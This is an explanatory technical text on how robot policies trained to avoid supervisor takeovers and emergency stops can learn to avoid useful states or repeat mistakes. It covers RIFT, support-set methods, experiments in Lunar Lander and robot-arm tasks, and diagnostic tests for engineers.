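When a learning system marks the wrong states or actions as bad, the error is easy to miss during training because the takeover rate may still fall. A doorway robot that parks in the corridor alarms its supervisor no more than one that drives safely through the door. Wrong marks can also leave the original mistake in place, so the robot keeps turning towards the stair and only gets better at recovering afterwards. To tell these policies apart, an engineer has to watch them act and measure more than takeovers.

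### Few takeovers and no work done

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, work out which policies remain possible once a learner avoids takeovers. They study emergency stops, which show that something was unacceptable but not what to do instead. Let φ(s, a) be the chance that the supervisor stops the robot when it takes action a in state s. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy spends taking that action in that state, with later steps discounted. Then

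takeover rate = sum of d(s, a) × φ(s, a) over all states and actions

Suppose the supervisor stops the doorway robot only when it comes within a metre of the stair. A policy that drives through the door has a takeover rate of zero, but so do policies that wait in the corridor or drive in circles. All three get the same takeover penalty, so training could produce any of them.

The geometry in the title describes this problem. The possible values of d form a solid with flat faces, and because the takeover rate is a weighted sum, the policies with the lowest rate make up one face. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, that face is a single point, and avoiding takeovers is the same as doing the task perfectly. If the supervisor objects to only one action in one state, the face is large and includes many useless policies. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative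 a supervisor is by the largest difference in task reward between two policies on this face. When that difference is small, it matters little which of these policies training finds.

An action can be ruled out even if the supervisor never objects to it directly. Nobody stops the robot during the wrong turn at step 20, but if every path from there ends in a takeover, no takeover-free policy can include that turn. This gives the robot a reason to avoid the turn, but no reason to go through the door.

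The researchers demonstrated the problem in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. They wrote a rule that stopped the craft whenever it was descending too fast near the ground. A learner trained only to avoid these stops did so by staying away from the ground. Its behaviour also varied a lot between training runs, as expected when many policies avoid the penalty equally well. In Half Cheetah, where a simulated animal should run as fast as possible, a similar learner bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

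Being near the ground is a harmless precursor, since a craft has to get there to land. The stops in this experiment were still correct, because descending too fast is a mistake. A policy can therefore learn to avoid harmless states even when every mark is on a real error, if nothing else in training rewards the task.

The penalty-only learner is a version of RLIF, but its data include none of the supervisor's driving because the supervisor here only stops the craft. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a problem with learning from emergency stops than with learning from takeovers in general.

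### Staying close to an earlier policy

The repair that Pronovost and colleagues propose is Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT). It uses a prior policy, which is the policy the robot had before it learned from takeovers, often from behaviour cloning. Among the policies that avoid takeovers, RIFT favours those that act like the prior. It looks for the policy π that maximises

expected total of γᵗ × [−φ(s, a) − ω × D(π, π₀)] over all steps t

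where π₀ is the prior policy, D measures how differently the two policies choose actions in the current state, and ω sets how much that difference matters. With ω at zero, only the takeover penalty is left.

The robot drives until the supervisor stops it or the run ends. The system gives a reward of −1 to the step that triggered a stop and 0 to every other step, then retrains the policy with both terms. This repeats until takeovers are rare enough. The method requires the prior's probability of choosing each action, but not the reward the prior was trained on, so a policy cloned from demonstrations can serve as the prior. The method can also reuse data from earlier rounds.

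In Lunar Lander, the second term was roughly 0.2 times the squared distance between the new action and the prior's usual action, on a scale where each control runs from −1 to 1. An action 0.5 away from the prior's adds a penalty of 0.05. Without discounting, twenty such steps add up to the same penalty as one takeover, so the policy can change course to avoid a takeover but is discouraged from abandoning the prior's behavior altogether. Under the rule against fast descents, RIFT learned to land.

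Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective never needs more takeovers than the prior, and needs fewer unless the prior's rate was already as low as possible. This does not guarantee that the policy performs the task well. They also prove that no way of choosing among takeover-free policies suits every possible task. RIFT works when the prior contains useful information that the takeovers lack.

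One test of this used a prior policy trained only on the takeover penalty. The prior succeeded in nearly 50% of runs, but RIFT hardly improved it, because staying close to it added no information beyond the takeovers. A prior also cannot make up for every gap in the supervision. When the takeover rule was based only on the craft's sideways movement, the RIFT policies that failed crashed into the ground, which the rule did not cover.

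When the supervisor takes over at step 30, a prior that already drives up to the doorway would help keep the sound approach while the penalty changes the turn. But RIFT would not solve the problem of a supervisor who takes over at step 17 on every run. With a small ω, the robot would still stop short of the door, as it would under RLIF. A larger ω might keep the robot moving, but it would also preserve more of the wrong turn.

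### When the supervisor stops good behaviour

Pronovost and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by extending the descent-speed rule to some or all of the states an expert passed through while descending. The penalty-only learner again stayed away from the ground. RIFT learned to land more slowly than the expert or the prior, and some of its policies circled back for a second attempt when the first landing failed.

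This result is encouraging, but it depended on a slower landing still being available. The doorway robot has no such alternative, because the supervisor takes over at step 17. An engineer who suspects that takeovers are interrupting good behaviour should check whether any successful run could finish without one. If none could, the system cannot learn the task from a takeover penalty alone.

### Late and mistaken stops

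In another set of tests, the simulated supervisor objected to any action that was clearly worse than the expert's, but the stop came a fixed number of steps later. If the run ended before then, the stop fell on its last step. The table gives the average success rate, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Delay in steps | Penalty only | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 ± 0.16 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.46 ± 0.21 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
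| 8 | 0.27 ± 0.25 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.44 ± 0.19 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.39 ± 0.20 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.35 ± 0.27 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |

The intervals for the penalty-only learner overlap at every delay up to 20 steps, so these figures do not show a steady decline, but its results clearly collapse at 32 steps. For a robot that takes ten steps a second, 32 steps is about three seconds, and the drivers in Mole and colleagues' simulator took longer than that to react to gentle steering faults. RIFT's results hardly changed, but each test used a constant delay, whereas a person's lag varies from one takeover to the next.

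The researchers also made the supervisor unreliable in two ways. It raised false alarms, stopping a run when nothing was wrong, and it missed takeovers, failing to step in when there was a mistake.

| Chance of an error by the supervisor | False alarms: penalty only | False alarms: RIFT | Missed takeovers: penalty only | Missed takeovers: RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
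| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The probabilities in the first column mean different things for the two kinds of error. For false alarms, 0.99 is the chance of at least one during a successful run of typical length, or about 2.3% per step if the run lasts 200 steps. For missed takeovers, 0.99 is the chance, at each step where the supervisor should have stepped in, that they overlook the mistake.

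False alarms hurt RIFT more than missed takeovers do, because a false alarm ends the run and the learner rarely reaches later states. A missed takeover only weakens the penalty. If the supervisor misses 99% of mistakes, the average penalty for a mistake shrinks from −1 to −0.01, which has the same effect as making ω a hundred times larger. RIFT can tolerate this because it works almost equally well when ω varies by a factor of at least ten, and sometimes a hundred.

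These false alarms were spread evenly, as in Luo and colleagues' simulations. The experiment with the expert's own descent is a better guide for a supervisor who distrusts one particular doorway.

### Whether a stop ends the run

A detail of the software can produce the same avoidance. When a supervisor stops the robot, a learning system can treat the run as finished, with no future reward to count. Or it can treat the recording as cut short, and estimate what the robot would have gone on to earn. If e is 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, the two targets for the value of the last action are

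run finished: −e

recording cut short: −e + γ × V(s′)

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the next state, s′, is worth 5. Without a stop, the action would be worth 4.95. If the recording is only cut short, the stop lowers this by 1, to 3.95. If the run counts as finished, the action is worth −1, so the stop lowers the action's value by 5.95 instead of the intended 1.

Pronovost and colleagues showed how strong this effect is by setting the penalty to zero. The policy should then have stayed close to the prior. But when the software treated stops as the end of the run, the policy still learned to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore uses the second target.

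None of these experiments involved human supervisors. In Lunar Lander, a simulated supervisor watched 2.5 million steps of training, which would take a person nearly 70 hours at ten steps a second. Human interventions might also be more informative than those triggered by a rule about descent speed. Someone who steps in when progress stalls, as the participants in *Q-OIL* did, would probably stop a craft that kept hovering.

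### The cost of excluding useful states

Deliberately keeping a learner away from harmless states can make sense. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) uses emergency stops to shrink the part of the world that a robot has to explore. A run ends whenever the robot leaves the support set, which contains the states in which it may continue. A supervisor can enforce this set with a stop button, or software can build it from recordings of an expert. The robot receives the task's own reward, and nothing more after a stop, so it can't earn reward merely by avoiding the supervisor.

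If the support set includes every state the expert ever visits, the best policy within it does at least as well as the expert. If it leaves some of them out, then

reward lost compared with the expert ≤ H × sum of h(s) over the excluded states

H is the number of steps in a run, each worth at most 1, and h(s) is the chance that the expert visits state s at least once in a run. If a run has 100 steps and the stops exclude two states that the expert visits in 1% of runs each, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100. But if the stops exclude the spot in front of the doorway, which the expert crosses on every run, the limit is 100, so it guarantees nothing.

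Before training, an engineer can count how many successful runs pass through each state that the labels would mark as bad. A high count does not rule out a bad action in that state, but it is a good reason to mark the action instead of the state.

In return, the robot learns faster. The known upper limits on how much reward a learner loses while exploring typically grow with the square of the number of states, so halving the states can cut the limit to about a quarter. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this on a slippery grid, where a character moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. When they excluded the half of the squares that the expert was least likely to visit, learning was much faster and final performance was only slightly lower. Excluding more squares eventually removed some that the character needed to reach the goal, and performance dropped much further.

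Excluding states can improve the result. Without stops, many policies for the simulated cheetah got stuck in poor habits, such as flipping onto its back and scooting along. Stops removed those states from training, and the policies trained with stops ran better. If the stops exclude too much, the engineer can remove the stops and continue training in the full environment, provided a task reward is available.

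A single support set does not catch a robot that never moves, because the expert starts in the same place. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest using a separate set for each time step, so that a robot still at the start after a few steps would be stopped. Another option is to end the run when the robot visits a state more often than the expert did. They leave testing these ideas to later work.

### Perfect recoveries from repeated mistakes

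A policy can have the opposite fault and keep making the mistake that led to the takeovers. Spencer and colleagues give a small example with two choices. At the first junction, going left leads to trouble and going right avoids it. Whenever the learner gets into trouble, the expert takes over and goes left to recover. The next table scores the four possible policies, counting one point for each bad state and one for each recovery action that differs from the expert's:

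| First choice | Choice when in trouble | Bad states | Errors in copying the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

A method that trains only on recoveries, such as HG-DAgger, uses only the last column. Three policies have a perfect score there, but one of them gets into trouble every time. At the doorway, a robot with this policy would always turn towards the stair and then back away exactly as the supervisor did. Expert Intervention Learning also uses the column of bad states, which separates this policy from the two that go right.

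The example doesn't show how common this behaviour is. In practice, a policy usually starts with some demonstrations of the whole task, which would include the right first choice.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FailPoint-X*, tested what recoveries do to a policy that has already learned from demonstrations. They let a simulated robot arm fail, saved its states, and had a person take over from moments around the start of each failure. They then trained copies of the same policy in different ways, with the same number of updates each. Every copy had to finish the task without help, both from failures it had not seen in training and from normal starting positions, within 1,200 steps (one minute):

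| Further training | Success from saved failures | Success from normal starts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| Original demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Human recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Recoveries and demonstrations, half each | 45.3% | 27.5% |
| Recoveries and failed runs, weighted by a value function | 53.5% | 19.7% |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the first covers only the three easier difficulty levels, but each shows a large effect. Training on recoveries alone more than doubled the policy's success rate when starting from failures, while extra training on demonstrations did not improve that rate. Training on recoveries alone also reduced the success rate from normal starts by about two-thirds.

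This does not mean that the policy kept making the original mistakes, because many failed runs ran out of time. The operator moved the arm slowly, and the policy copied that pace. Of its 61 successes from normal starts, 59 took more than 1.1 times as long as an average demonstration. Li and colleagues also used one operator and trained each version only once. The experiment still gives good reason to test from both kinds of start, since either column alone would give a misleading picture of the recoveries.

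### Counting takeovers and successes separately

The first test is to run the policy under its usual supervisor and record the share of runs with at least one takeover, then run it without a supervisor and record the share that complete the task. Pronovost and colleagues report both measures. If a failure would be dangerous, the engineer can use a simulator or make the failure harmless. At the doorway, the engineer could put a barrier across the top of the stair and count any contact with it as a fall.

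| Takeovers | Success without a supervisor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few | High | The policy has learned the task |
| Few | Low | The policy avoids states it needs, or the supervisor overlooks some failures |
| Many | Low | The policy still makes the mistake |
| Many | High | The supervisor steps in unnecessarily, or will not wait for the policy to recover |

The fourth pattern would appear if the robot had learned the correct turn but the supervisor at step 17 still didn't trust it. Further training on those takeovers could undo what the robot has learned. Interpreting the second pattern requires looking at the failed runs. A robot that waits in the corridor is avoiding the doorway. If a craft crashes while its supervisor watches only its sideways movement, it is failing in a way nobody penalised.

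The takeover rate has to include automatic interventions. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), people controlled a robot for only 0.77% of the training steps, but the figure rises to 56.04% when the system's automatic interventions are included. The lower figure measures how much work people had to do, not how well the policy would manage alone.

In a supervised run, the policy acts entirely by itself only until the first takeover. After that, the robot is where the person put it. *RaC* ends each run after a takeover for a similar reason, because later states would come from a mixture of human and policy actions.

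Measuring only the success rate can also leave a fault undetected, because a policy can make unnecessary recovery movements and still succeed. Jiang and colleagues found such movements in their trained policies by counting them in ten successful runs for each condition. An engineer should therefore also record how long each successful run takes and how often the robot backs away unnecessarily.

### Looking for states the policy no longer visits

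The next test is to count visits to the suspected harmless precursors. The engineer lists the marked states that successful runs also pass through, then measures the share of unsupervised runs that reach each one before and after training. For a robot with camera images, a "state" has to be a region, such as the last metre before the door, because no two images are identical. All runs should begin from the same starting positions.

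Suppose the robot reached the doorway in 95 of 100 runs before training and in 20 of 100 afterwards. If its success rate also fell, the policy has probably learned to avoid the approach. If its success rate rose, it may have found a route that doesn't need the doorway. If the robot still reached the doorway in 95 runs but failed there, the policy hasn't learned to avoid the approach, and the problem is the action it takes next.

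The engineer should also record how long the robot stays in each region. A policy that drives up to the door and then waits would visit that region a normal number of times but stay there far longer than a successful run does.

### Starting runs just before a known error

A robot that avoids the approach never gets to show whether it has learned the correct turn. The engineer can test this by placing it at the doorway in the state it was in at step 19, with the same heading and speed, and letting it continue alone. Comparing this with runs from other points helps to locate the fault:

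| Start at step 0 | Start at step 19 | Start at step 30 | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops short of the door | Turns correctly | Either | Marks on the early approach |
| Stops short of the door | Backs away | Either | Marks on the doorway itself |
| Turns the wrong way and falls | Turns the wrong way and falls | Falls | The mistake has no effective mark, and the policy has not learned to recover |
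| Turns the wrong way, then recovers | Turns the wrong way, then recovers | Recovers | The policy has learned the recovery but not the turn |

The engineer may not know exactly when the error began. Li and colleagues had an annotator mark an interval for each failure, usually 10 to 40 frames long, from the earliest moment the failure could have begun to the moment it had certainly happened. They started their test runs in the middle of this interval, so the runs measured recovery. A test of whether the policy avoids the error has to start before the interval.

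The engineer should also run the original policy from the same starting points. Otherwise, they could credit the new training with successes that the original policy would have achieved anyway. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), the original policy typically failed again when restarted from states in which it had failed, but Li and colleagues' original policy completed the task from 22.2% of its saved failures.

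If both policies fail from a given start, the state may be too difficult for either. *RoboRecover* found that another policy could sometimes recover from a state that was hard for the first, so a different policy or a person is worth trying. Starting the run earlier can also help. The researchers went back 30 steps so that the robot started from a state with less accumulated error.

When restarting a robot in a simulator, the engineer has to restore more than its position. Li and colleagues also restored the gripper controller's state and cleared any stored observations and queued actions. Otherwise the robot might continue with a plan it had made before the restart. The test should also use errors that were not in the training data, because a policy could memorise the correct responses to errors it was trained on.

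### Retraining with other windows and lags

The previous tests show what is wrong with the policy, but not whether the labels caused it. To find out, the engineer can train new copies with the same data, starting network and number of updates, changing only the labels. If the labels use a window, the engineer could try lengths of 0, 5, 10 and 15 steps. If the method estimates the lag, the engineer could move the estimate a few steps earlier or later.

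If the robot returns to the doorway when the engineer shortens the window, the longer window was probably marking the approach as bad. If lengthening the window stops the wrong turn, the shorter window didn't include that turn. If a shorter window brings back both the approach and the wrong turn, the log probably contains takeovers with such different lags that no single window will suit them all. The engineer then has to separate early takeovers from late ones and label them differently.

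Another useful comparison is to train a policy with the same number of marks placed on randomly chosen steps. If that policy does just as well, the improvement did not come from marking the right steps. Luo and colleagues make a similar comparison using random takeovers.

Sometimes the robot avoids the door whichever labeling window is used. The data may then contain nothing that rewards going through it, as in Lunar Lander. Changing the labels will not help in that case, but adding demonstrations or a task reward, or anchoring the policy to a useful earlier one, might. If the system uses a takeover penalty, the engineer should also train a copy with the penalty set to zero. If that copy still learns to avoid takeovers, the software is probably treating each takeover as the end of the run.

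All of these comparisons need enough test runs to tell a real difference from chance. At a 5% significance level, it takes about 170 runs per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 65%. More test runs do not remove the variation between training runs, which was large for the penalty-only learner. Comparing versions therefore also requires training each one several times and averaging the results.
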